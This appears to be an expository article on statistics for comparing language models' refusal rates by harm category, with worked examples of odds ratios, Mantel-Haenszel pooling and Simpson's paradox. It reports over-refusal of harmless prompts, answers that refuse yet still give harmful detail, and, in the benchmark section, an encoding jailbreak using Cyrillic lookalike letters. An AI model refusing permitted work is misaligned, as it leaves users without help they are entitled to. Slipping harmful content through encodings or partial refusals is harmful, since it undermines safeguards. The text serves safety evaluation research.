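# Statistical methods for comparing refusal rates across harm categories in small safety evaluations

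## Refusal tests, harm categories and the basic statistics

A refusal evaluation tests which requests a language model declines. Evaluators collect prompts, send each one to the model, and have a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) label every answer as refusal or compliance. The *refusal rate* is the share of prompts that the model declines. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and researchers use them to compare two models, or one model before and after a change such as further training. Many of the tests are small, with perhaps a few dozen prompts spread over several kinds of harm, so evaluators have to judge whether a difference in refusal rates between two models is real or due to chance results on a handful of prompts.

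Sorting answers under two labels is a simplification. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses three: full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In its example of partial refusal, a model calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split for the responses of 16 recent models to 200 harmful prompts. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partially in 4% and answered without complying in 77%. A safety filter blocked another 2% of requests before the model could answer. An evaluator who wants only two labels has to decide how to classify the in-between cases, preferably before seeing the results. In a category of ten prompts, changing the label of one answer moves the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

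Refusal also differs from safety. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used a judge model to label refusal and harm separately, since an answer that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. An answer can also refuse and still be harmful. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model declines to name an injection dose and then describes in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many answers of this kind. The statistics in this section work for either refusal or harm, provided that the outcome takes two values and the same labelling rule applies to both sides of the comparison.

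### Harmful and harmless prompts

Röttger and colleagues built their test suite, XSTest, from both harmful and harmless prompts because a model could get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone by refusing everything, which would make it useless, or on harmless prompts alone by answering everything. XSTest mainly tests for over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless prompt, as when a model mistakes a question about buying a can of coke for one about cocaine.

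XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests, in ten types of 25. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, another uses figures of speech, and others ask about historical events or the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues made small edits to turn the safe prompts into unsafe ones, so a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. This gave only 200 unsafe prompts, because in the types that deal with discrimination and privacy one unsafe prompt serves as the contrast for two safe ones. They use the unsafe prompts mainly to check the findings from the safe ones, and do not offer them as a full test of safety. The suite is still in use. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports refusal rates on all 450 prompts, with separate figures for the safe and unsafe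 sets.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies, and pairs each request with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful prompt asks for a business model for a fake charity that diverts donations to personal gain. Its harmless partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations in that way. A model that refuses whenever it sees certain keywords will fail on the second prompt. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the harmless prompts are borderline and that developers might disagree about whether a model should answer them, so refusing a prompt from the harmless set is not always a mistake.

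The ten categories in JailbreakBench are true harm categories, each covering one broad kind of misuse. The ten types in XSTest instead sort harmless prompts by what makes them look dangerous. The groups in both suites are small, so one changed answer moves the refusal rate by four percentage points in an XSTest type and by ten in a JailbreakBench category.

Developers now test on a larger scale but still use both harmful and benign prompts. Anthropic tests both kinds in the same 16 policy areas and in seven languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety benchmarks for separate categories and how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

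More prompts do not always provide more information, however. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public suites and found that the classic over-refusal suites were close to saturated, because the models already answered almost everything they should. OpenAI reports the same problem with its older standard safety tests and now uses conversations chosen because its existing models did not yet handle them well. If one model refuses one of 250 safe prompts and another refuses three, they differ on at most four prompts. The same refusal counts would give the same limit in a suite of any size.

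### Why evaluators look at each harm category

Models respond differently to different kinds of harmful prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which a consortium of companies and universities published in October 2026, measures these differences. It tests jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards, but it also has a baseline in which the harmful prompts are unaltered. For the baseline, the researchers sent 24 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories to eight openly available models, which gives 192 answers per category. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

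| Hazard category | Unsafe answers out of 192 | Baseline unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% |
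| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% |

The highest rate of unsafe answers is 13 times the lowest. An answer that isn't a refusal can still break no rules, so the unsafe rate is not simply one minus the refusal rate. These rates also don't estimate how models handle requests about violent crime in general, because Maple and colleagues kept only prompts that at least two of 12 screening models had answered unsafely, favoured those that most of the other models had handled safely, and then chose the final 24 by hand.

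The three unsafe answers in the top row came from at most three models, so at least five of the eight gave no unsafe answers in the violent crimes category. That category provides no evidence about which of those models are safer than others.

Li and colleagues also found a wide spread in refusals. Their 200 prompts included ten in each of 14 categories and another 60 from real user conversations. Across the 16 models, non-compliance was 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but 47% for specialized advice, which includes medical and legal questions. The low figure is not necessarily a failure, because the standard that Maple and colleagues apply permits a full answer in that category if the model adds a disclaimer. They left the category out of their benchmark for this reason.

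An overall refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts, so two evaluators could correctly report different rates for the same model. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests about violent crime and 47% of requests for specialized advice. Its overall refusal rate would be 71% on a test with equal numbers of both, but about 90% on a test with nine violent-crime prompts for every request for advice.

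A breakdown by category can also show where a difference comes from. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds ahead of the user's message), 94.67% of its answers were harmless, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from one area, illegal substances, but a reader who saw only the totals might infer a slight weakening everywhere.

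### Odds, differences and uncertainty

Because categories differ so much, a fair comparison of two models usually starts within each category and then combines the results. Statisticians call a group used this way a *stratum* (plural *strata*). The measures within a stratum need only four counts.

Suppose that an older and a newer version of a model each face ten fraud prompts, with these results:

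| | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate | Odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9 ÷ 1 = 9 |
| Older version | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |

The *risk difference* is one refusal rate minus the other, here 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. "Risk" is a term from medicine and means only the proportion of cases in which the event happened. The *odds* of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of answers. The *odds ratio* is the newer version's odds divided by the older version's, here 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6. An odds ratio of 1 means the two versions refuse equally often, and a value above 1 means the newer one refuses more often.

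The newer version refuses 1.5 times as often (90 ÷ 60 = 1.5), although the odds ratio of 6 could be misread as six times as often. Richardson, Dwan and Kanellopoulou (2023) warn medical reviewers about this confusion in *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference*. The two ratios are nearly equal for rare events but differ widely for common ones, such as refusals of harmful prompts.

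The risk difference is easier to read, and Richardson and colleagues recommend it for working out practical consequences. The odds ratio, however, describes the same gap whichever outcome the evaluator counts. Counting answers instead of refusals changes it from 6 to 1/6. The odds ratio also never predicts an impossible rate. If the older version already refuses 90% of prompts in a category, that rate cannot rise by 30 points, but multiplying its odds of 9 by 6 gives odds of 54, or a refusal rate of about 98%. Partly for this reason, the Mantel-Haenszel estimator, a standard tool for combining categories, produces a single odds ratio.

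None of these figures shows how far to trust a result from 20 answers. One way to judge this is to calculate how easily chance could have produced it. The calculation assumes that the two versions do not differ and that the five answered prompts fell among the 20 at random. There are 15,504 ways to pick five out of 20, and 4,704 of them split the five between the versions at least as unevenly as four to one, in either direction. That share, 0.30, is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference and every other assumption held. One of those assumptions is that the 20 answers are independent. If both versions had faced the same ten prompts, a better analysis would use the discordant pairs, the prompts that one version refused and the other answered.

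By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value of 0.30 is well above that threshold, but it does not mean that there is a 30% chance of "no difference" or that the versions behave alike. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list both readings among 25 common errors. They also note that in a small study, random variation can hide even a large effect.

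A *confidence interval* is more informative because it gives a range of sizes for the difference. A 95% interval contains roughly every value that a test would not reject at the 0.05 level. For the fraud prompts, Newcombe's method, which works fairly well with small samples, puts the risk difference between −8 and 60 percentage points. The data are compatible with the newer version refusing anywhere from slightly less often to far more often than the old one.

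For the odds ratio the usual method works on its logarithm. The standard error, a measure of the typical chance variation in an estimate, is the square root of the sum of one over each count:

√(1/9 + 1/1 + 1/6 + 1/4) = √1.53 ≈ 1.24

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 6 and converting back gives an interval from about 0.5 to 68. The formula is only a rough guide with counts this low, but it shows that the newer version's single answered prompt contributes more to the uncertainty than the other 19 outcomes combined (1 of the 1.53 under the square root).

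The "95%" describes the method rather than any one interval. If evaluators calculated such intervals repeatedly, with valid assumptions each time, about 95% of them would contain the true value. Richardson and colleagues say that, "broadly speaking", one can be 95% certain the true value lies inside the interval, but Greenland and colleagues would reject this looser reading. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, although many still overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

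### Fifty answers, five at a time

In an evaluation with ten harm categories and five prompts in each, every model gives 50 answers. If a model refuses 40 of them, its refusal rate is 80%, and a 95% interval by Wilson's method, another standard choice for small samples, runs from 67% to 89%, which is wide but usable. If the same model refuses four of the five fraud prompts, its fraud refusal rate is also 80%, but the interval runs from 38% to 96%. One different answer would change the overall rate by two percentage points and the fraud rate by 20. Models differ most at the category level, so the evaluator wants to compare them there, but has only five answers from each model in each category.

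## Choosing the comparison and laying out the tables

In an invented evaluation, two models, A and B, answer the same 30 harmful prompts, six in each of five harm categories. Each category has a two-by-two table, with a row for each model and a column for each outcome. The five tables are stacked here, with the totals at the bottom.

| Category | Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | A | 6 | 0 |
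| | B | 6 | 0 |
| Cybercrime | A | 5 | 1 |
| | B | 3 | 3 |
| Fraud | A | 4 | 2 |
| | B | 2 | 4 |
| Harassment | A | 6 | 0 |
| | B | 4 | 2 |
| Misinformation | A | 3 | 3 |
| | B | 1 | 5 |
| **All prompts** | A | 24 | 6 |
| | B | 16 | 14 |

A refused 80% of the prompts and B refused 53%, a difference of 27 percentage points. Both models refused all six violence prompts, so that category adds nothing to a pooled odds ratio. In each of the other four categories, A refused two more prompts than B.

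### Four questions and their tables

Evaluators can ask at least four questions about refusals, and each needs a different table of counts. The columns are always "refused" and "answered", but the rows depend on the question.

| Question | Rows of each table | Tables in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does A refuse more than B, allowing for category? | Model A, model B | Five, combined |
| Does the gap between A and B differ between categories? | Model A, model B | Five, kept apart |
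| Does one model refuse less in one category than in another? | The categories | One for each model |
| Does a model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones? | Harmful prompts, harmless prompts | None, since all 30 prompts are harmful |

A combined figure, such as a common odds ratio, can show whether A refuses more often than B, but not whether the gap is wider for fraud than for harassment.

The choice of measure can affect whether the gap appears to differ between categories. A's lead is 33 percentage points in every category except violence, but the odds ratios for the same counts are 5 for cybercrime, 4 for fraud and 5 for misinformation, and harassment has no finite odds ratio because A answered none of its prompts. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) describes a risk factor that adds five percentage points to the risk in each of two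 patient groups, but doubles the risk in one and raises it by a third in the other. An evaluator should therefore choose the measure before testing whether the gap differs between categories.

A comparison between categories within one model is harder to interpret than a comparison between models on the same prompts, because prompts in different categories may differ in severity. B refused all six violence prompts and one of the six misinformation prompts, but the misinformation requests may be milder.

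### Two kinds of pair

The phrase "paired safe and unsafe outcomes" has two meanings. One is two outcomes on the same prompt, as when A refuses a fraud request and B answers it. The example contains 30 such pairs, but the five tables don't show them. A refused four fraud prompts and B refused two. If B's two were among A's four, the models disagreed on two prompts, but if B refused the two that A answered, they disagreed on all six. The evaluator can tell which happened only by keeping the results for each prompt. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a study of encoded prompts, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept such records for only one of their three conditions, so they had to treat the conditions as unpaired when comparing them. They warn that the resulting intervals may be too wide.

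A pair can also be a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart, both sent to the same model. JailbreakBench uses this design, and *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, extends it to matched triples. For such a pair, the desired result is that the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, which makes the pair discordant.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) use the word in yet another way in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, where they pair the severity of each prompt with the severity of the response to it.

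Suppose that one harm category contains ten harmful prompts and ten harmless counterparts, and a model responds as follows:

| | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate | Odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9 |
| Harmless prompts | 2 | 8 | 20% | 0.25 |

The odds ratio is 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36 and the risk difference is 70 percentage points. Medical researchers use the same two figures to judge how well a test tells sick people from healthy ones. They call the odds ratio the diagnostic odds ratio, as *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* explains, and the risk difference Youden's index. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that an index of 1 means the test is always right and 0 means it provides no information. A model that refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often has an index of 0, whatever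 its refusal rate.

Comparing two models on this measure takes two such tables and a *ratio of odds ratios*. If a second model refuses eight of the harmful prompts and four of the harmless ones, its odds ratio is 4 ÷ 0.67 = 6, and the ratio of the two is 36 ÷ 6 = 6. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, describe the general method of comparing two estimates through their standard errors. For two odds ratios, *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* applies it on the logarithmic scale, where the variances (the squared standard errors) add up:

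√(1/9 + 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6) = √2.78 ≈ 1.67

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.2 to 157. Forty answers are far too few to show which model discriminates better, even though one odds ratio is six times the other. The formula also assumes that the two tables are independent, so it doesn't suit two models that answered the same 20 prompts.

### Why harmful prompts are not enough

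Zhang and colleagues show what an evaluation can miss if it uses only harmful prompts. They tested four small open models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and their 100 harmless counterparts. Each model received every request in plain text and in an encoded version, which replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and included a short introduction stating that the request was encoded. Attackers use encodings like this in the hope of getting past a model's safety training. The gap in the table is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points.

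| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

All four models look similarly safe when judged only on encoded harmful prompts, of which they refused between 91% and 99%. Llama had the highest rate, but it also refused 99% of the harmless prompts, so it didn't distinguish between the two sets. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful prompts but answered most of the harmless ones.

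The researchers also sent the introduction with unencoded text. The introduction alone raised Llama's refusal rate for harmless prompts from 10% to 83%, but barely changed Qwen's. With text encoded in bold mathematical letters, Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts still differed by 18 points, so its complete failure to distinguish them is specific to the Cyrillic letters. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse such text, which few legitimate users send.

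Between the first and last published stages of Tülu 3's safety and instruction training, the gap between its refusal rates on encoded harmful and encoded harmless prompts widened from 20 to 46 points. Refusal of the harmful prompts fell from 99% to 94%, while refusal of the harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%. Without the harmless prompts, the change would have looked like a slight weakening.

The odds ratio and the risk difference can rank results differently. Mistral's plain-text results give an odds ratio of about 61 and a risk difference of 37 points, while Qwen's encoded results give an odds ratio of only about 24 but a risk difference of 61 points. Mistral's odds ratio is so high because it refused just one harmless prompt in 100. A second such refusal would have cut the ratio to about 30. The two refusal rates are more useful than either summary for a reader who wants to know how many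 harmful requests a model stops and how many harmless ones it blocks.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected much more data on both kinds of error. They tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, with over 7.1 million answers in total, and measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. On OR-Bench, which is built around harmless prompts that look risky, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts but answered 29.71% of the harmful ones unsafely. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still answered 11.70% of the harmful ones unsafely. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures.

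Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.032. This is too little evidence for Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that a model's refusal rate is essentially uninformative about its vulnerability to harmful requests. The usual approximation for 21 independent models gives a 95% interval from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship could exist. Several of the models also belong to the same family, so they aren't fully independent. The individual models are better evidence, since Airavata alone shows that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety.

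Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to respond one way. Applied to refusals, it measures a model's ability to recognise harm as *d′* ("d-prime"), which equals z(harmful refusal rate) − z(harmless refusal rate). The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. For the refusal rates of 90% and 20% above, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. A model that refused 98% of the harmful prompts and 50% of the harmless ones would have about the same d′, which means it would be no better at recognising harm but more inclined to refuse.

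*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this method to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. Every model was more inclined to refuse under system prompts that stressed refusing than under those that stressed answering, while the effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. The three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open ones. An evaluator who tests a new system prompt on harmful prompts alone could easily mistake a general rise in refusals for better judgement.

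### When totals mislead

Even a harmful-only comparison can go wrong if the evaluator adds up all categories and the two models faced different mixes of prompts. Imagine that A had received 20 prompts about violence and ten about misinformation, and B ten about violence and 20 about misinformation:

| | A refused | A's rate | B refused | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16 of 20 | 80% | 9 of 10 | 90% |
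| Misinformation | 1 of 10 | 10% | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Total | 17 of 30 | 57% | 13 of 30 | 43% |

B refuses more often in both categories, yet A has the higher overall refusal rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because each overall rate is an average of the category rates weighted by the number of prompts, and two-thirds of A's prompts came from the category that both models usually refuse, compared with one-third of B's. With equal numbers of prompts in the two categories, A's overall rate would be 45% and B's 55%.

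The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a case from the Covid-19 pandemic. In early data, Italy had a higher death rate among people with confirmed infections than China, but within every age group the rate was higher in China.

This reversal cannot arise when both models answer the same prompts, or different prompts in the same category proportions, because each category then has the same weight in both totals. Hu and colleagues' main data met neither condition, with 289 prompts for GPT-4 and 961 for GPT-5.1, and they warn that these data don't support an unadjusted comparison of the two models. In a second evaluation, they gave six models the same 600 prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas compared refusal rates for prompts about different demographic groups, reweighting the prompts so that harmful ones made up the same share of each group. This changed the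 rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken.

Even with identical prompts, the odds ratio for the totals can differ from the odds ratio in every category. Suppose A refuses nine of ten prompts in one category and five of ten in another, while B refuses five and one. The odds ratio is 9 in both categories, but the totals are 14 of 20 and six of 20, which give an odds ratio of only 5.4. The risk difference is 40 points in each category and 40 overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that having the same mix of categories keeps the overall risk difference within the range of the category values, but doesn't guarantee this for the odds ratio. In the running example, the totals give an odds ratio of (24 ÷ 6) ÷ (16 ÷ 14) = 3.5, which is lower than in any category where it can be calculated. An evaluator who wants one odds ratio should pool the five tables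 rather than the raw counts.

### What counts as a refusal

All these tables have two columns, and the rule for sorting answers into them can change the result. Röttger and colleagues tested an early version of Llama 2 on 25 harmless prompts that use figures of speech. The model fully refused 12% and partially refused another 68%. For harmless prompts about historical events, the figures were 32% and 4%. The model therefore over-refuses historical prompts more often if only full refusals count, but over-refuses figures of speech more often, by 80% to 36%, if partial refusals count as well.

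Safe answers that aren't refusals cause a different problem. A model may redirect a harmful request to something harmless or ask what the user intends. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, count both clean refusals and safe redirections as safe, and use a third label, "disputed", for cases without a stable verdict. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, and use six labels to avoid this. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) gives each response two yes-or-no labels, one for refusal and one for unsafe compliance, and both can be "yes". Two labels seem better for a small evaluation because each produces its own two-by-two table, whereas six labels would spread a few dozen answers over six columns.

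Long hedges are easy to misclassify. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that an automated judge had labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 contained a substantive answer.

The analysis also needs a rule for empty answers, because a blocked request is a refusal from the user's point of view, whereas a blank caused by a technical fault provides no information about safety. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave zero points to all 41 blank responses among its 4,012. In a larger follow-up run, the researchers used logs to trace all 47 of Claude Fable 5's failures to content filtering, but they couldn't establish why the same model had returned six blanks in the original run. RefusalBench originally counted non-responsive answers as refusals. In a later check, one judge labelled 58.1% of the responses it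 assessed as non-responsive, many of them long technical answers, and the researchers dropped the category from their definition of refusal for that check.

Zhang and colleagues had a related problem, because models often just repeated the encoded text. Their judge was instructed to count these echoes as refusals. One encoding inserted invisible characters between letters. With it, the gap between the final Tülu 3 model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests was 17 points when echoes counted as refusals, 24 when they counted as answers and 69 when they were left out. The researchers decided this result was too unstable to report. With the Cyrillic letters, the three ways of counting differed by at most four points.

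In a category of six prompts, a single blank response can matter as much. If one of B's three cybercrime refusals was actually blank, the odds ratio between A and B is 5 when the blank counts as a refusal, 7.5 when the evaluator leaves it out and 10 when it counts as an answer. Leaving it out also gives the models different mixes of prompts. It is safest to record blanks under their own label and repeat the analysis under each of these three rules.

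### Fixing the categories in advance

Evaluators should also settle the categories before they see the results. A request for a phishing email could be classified as fraud or cybercrime. If A refused it and B answered it, moving it from fraud to cybercrime would change the fraud odds ratio from 4 to 2.25 and the cybercrime odds ratio from 5 to 8, even though neither model's response had changed. Merging categories gives evaluators more choices, since five categories can be grouped in 52 ways, from keeping them all separate to combining them into one.

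Choosing which categories to compare after seeing the counts has a similar effect. B refused six of six violence prompts and one of six misinformation prompts, and the same kind of calculation as for the fraud prompts gives a p-value of 0.015. That p-value would be valid if the evaluator had planned this comparison. But five categories form ten pairs, and picking the most extreme pair amounts to searching all ten. Multiplying the p-value by ten, a simple and cautious correction, gives 0.15.

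The same applies to any cut-off or filter that an evaluator can adjust. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they set all their thresholds on the same 200 prompts they report on, and they propose to repeat the study by fixing the settings on one set of prompts and measuring the results on another. A small evaluation rarely has enough prompts to split this way, so evaluators should write down the categories, the labelling rule and the main comparison before they send the first prompt.

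## Pooling categories with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their method of pooling two-by-two tables in 1959 for case-control studies. In these studies, researchers compare people who have a disease (the cases) with people who don't (the controls) by counting how many in each group had an earlier exposure, such as smoking. Age affects both smoking and disease, so the researchers sort everyone into age bands, make one table for each band and pool the tables. In a refusal evaluation, the harm categories replace the age bands.

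Case-control studies rely on the odds ratio because the researchers decide how many cases and controls to recruit, so the share of smokers in the study who are ill is a poor guide to the risk of illness among smokers in general. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it has the same value whether one compares smoking between ill and healthy people or illness between smokers and non-smokers. Fidler and Nagelkerke (2013) point out in *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure Revisited* that the pooled estimate keeps this symmetry. Logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes, may not keep it. In their survey data on smoking and a herpes virus, logistic regression gave an adjusted odds ratio of 1.54 with infection as the outcome and 1.59 with smoking.

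An evaluator can measure refusal rates directly, and so can calculate the risk difference as well as the odds ratio. Pooling categories affects these measures differently.

### The formula and its weights

Each category has four counts and a total, n:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | a | b |
| Model B | c | d |

The odds ratio for one category is ad ÷ bc. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

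Σ(ad/n) ÷ Σ(bc/n)

where Σ means "add up over all categories". Multiplying a category's odds ratio, ad/bc, by bc/n gives ad/n, which is that category's term in the top sum. The formula is therefore a weighted average of the category odds ratios, and the weight of each category is bc/n.

This weight gives more influence to categories that provide more information. Statisticians often weight estimates by the inverse of their variance, so that precise estimates count for more. The usual variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, or (a + d)/ad + (b + c)/bc. If the true odds ratio is 1, ad and bc are about equal, so the sum is about n/bc. Its inverse is bc/n, the Mantel-Haenszel weight. *An easy approach to the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance estimator* (Silcocks, 2005) notes that the match is only approximate when the odds ratio is far from 1.

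In the running example, every category has 12 answers, six from each model:

| Category | a | b | c | d | Odds ratio | ad/n | bc/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Cybercrime | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15/12 | 3/12 |
| Fraud | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16/12 | 4/12 |
| Harassment | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | infinite | 12/12 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15/12 | 3/12 |
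| **Sum** | | | | | | **58/12** | **10/12** |

The pooled odds ratio is (58/12) ÷ (10/12) = 5.8. Within a harm category, A's estimated odds of refusing are 5.8 times B's. If B refuses half the prompts in a category, that means a refusal rate of about 85% for A.

The Mantel-Haenszel formula still works when a category has a zero count, as harassment does. Harassment's own odds ratio is infinite, so a method that averages the separate odds ratios has to drop the category or alter its counts. The Mantel-Haenszel formula never divides by a single category's counts. Harassment adds 12/12 to the top sum and nothing to the bottom one, which raises the pooled value. Dropping harassment would lower the result to 46 ÷ 10 = 4.6 and discard a category in which A refused everything and B did not.

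The violence category adds nothing to either sum because both models refused every violence prompt, which leaves the "answered" column empty. Fidler and Nagelkerke explain that the method ignores any stratum in which a row or column total is zero. The pooled odds ratio would still be 5.8 with a thousand more violence prompts that both models refused.

A single odds ratio describes all the categories only if the true odds ratio is about the same in each, an assumption called homogeneity. The refusal rates themselves can differ between categories. A Penn State statistics course gives an example with four strata, where the two rates being compared are 50% and 25%, 40% and 18%, 30% and 12%, and 20% and 8%. The odds ratio is about 3 in every stratum, even though the risk difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 12. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding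 and Clayton, 2014) reports that Mantel and Haenszel considered the assumption "usually untenable", but argues that the estimator's usefulness depends on the odds ratios being roughly stable.

### The confidence interval

For more than twenty years after 1959, the estimator had no generally accepted formula for its variance. James Robins, Norman Breslow and Sander Greenland supplied one in 1986, and it is now the standard choice. It needs four quantities from each category:

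- R = ad/n and S = bc/n, the two terms in the table above
- P = (a + d)/n, the share of outcomes that are refusals by A or answers by B
- Q = (b + c)/n, the share that are answers by A or refusals by B

The variance of the logarithm of the pooled odds ratio is

ΣPR ÷ 2(ΣR)² + Σ(PS + QR) ÷ 2(ΣR)(ΣS) + ΣQS ÷ 2(ΣS)²

In the running example, P is 8/12 and Q is 4/12 in each of the four categories that contribute. In the violence category, P and Q are both 6/12, but R and S are zero, so every product is zero.

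| Category | R | S | PR | PS + QR | QS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybercrime | 1.250 | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| Fraud | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| Harassment | 1.000 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 1.250 | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| **Sum** | **4.833** | **0.833** | **3.222** | **2.167** | **0.278** |

The three terms of the variance are:

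- 3.222 ÷ (2 × 4.833²) = 0.069
- 2.167 ÷ (2 × 4.833 × 0.833) = 0.269
- 0.278 ÷ (2 × 0.833²) = 0.200

They add up to 0.538, and the square root gives a standard error of 0.73. The logarithm of 5.8 is 1.758. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives 0.320 and 3.195, and exponentiating these gives a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 24.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the six prompts that A answered. The sum of S depends on them because every bc/n includes b. The two terms that divide by this sum make up 87% of the variance. More prompts that both models refuse would not narrow the interval.

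The Penn State course has a much larger worked example, a trial of a treatment against a placebo at six sites, with 532 patients in its tables. The pooled odds ratio is 1.84, with an interval from 1.28 to 2.66, so the upper limit is about twice the lower. In the running example, with 60 answers, the upper limit is about 18 times the lower.

Researchers who study exam fairness use the same estimator and have conventional labels for its size. By the cut-offs in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), an odds ratio of about 1.89 or more is large and one below about 1.53 is negligible. The interval for A and B runs from the negligible range to far above the threshold for large. These labels were designed for exam questions and aren't an established standard for refusals, but they help show how imprecisely 60 answers measure the size of the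 gap.

Silcocks shows that the variance formula reduces to familiar ones at two extremes: 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d for a single table, which was used earlier to compare two versions of a model on ten fraud prompts each, and the standard matched-pairs formula for many strata with two outcomes each. The running example falls between these extremes. It has few strata and few answers in each, which makes the normal approximation behind the interval less dependable. The formula also treats the two models' answers within a category as independent, although both models answered the same prompts.

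### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

The companion test checks whether one model refuses more than the other by a larger margin than chance would explain. William Cochran proposed a nearly identical test in 1954, and the test is now called the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. Keiding and Clayton believe that Mantel and Haenszel were unaware of Cochran's version.

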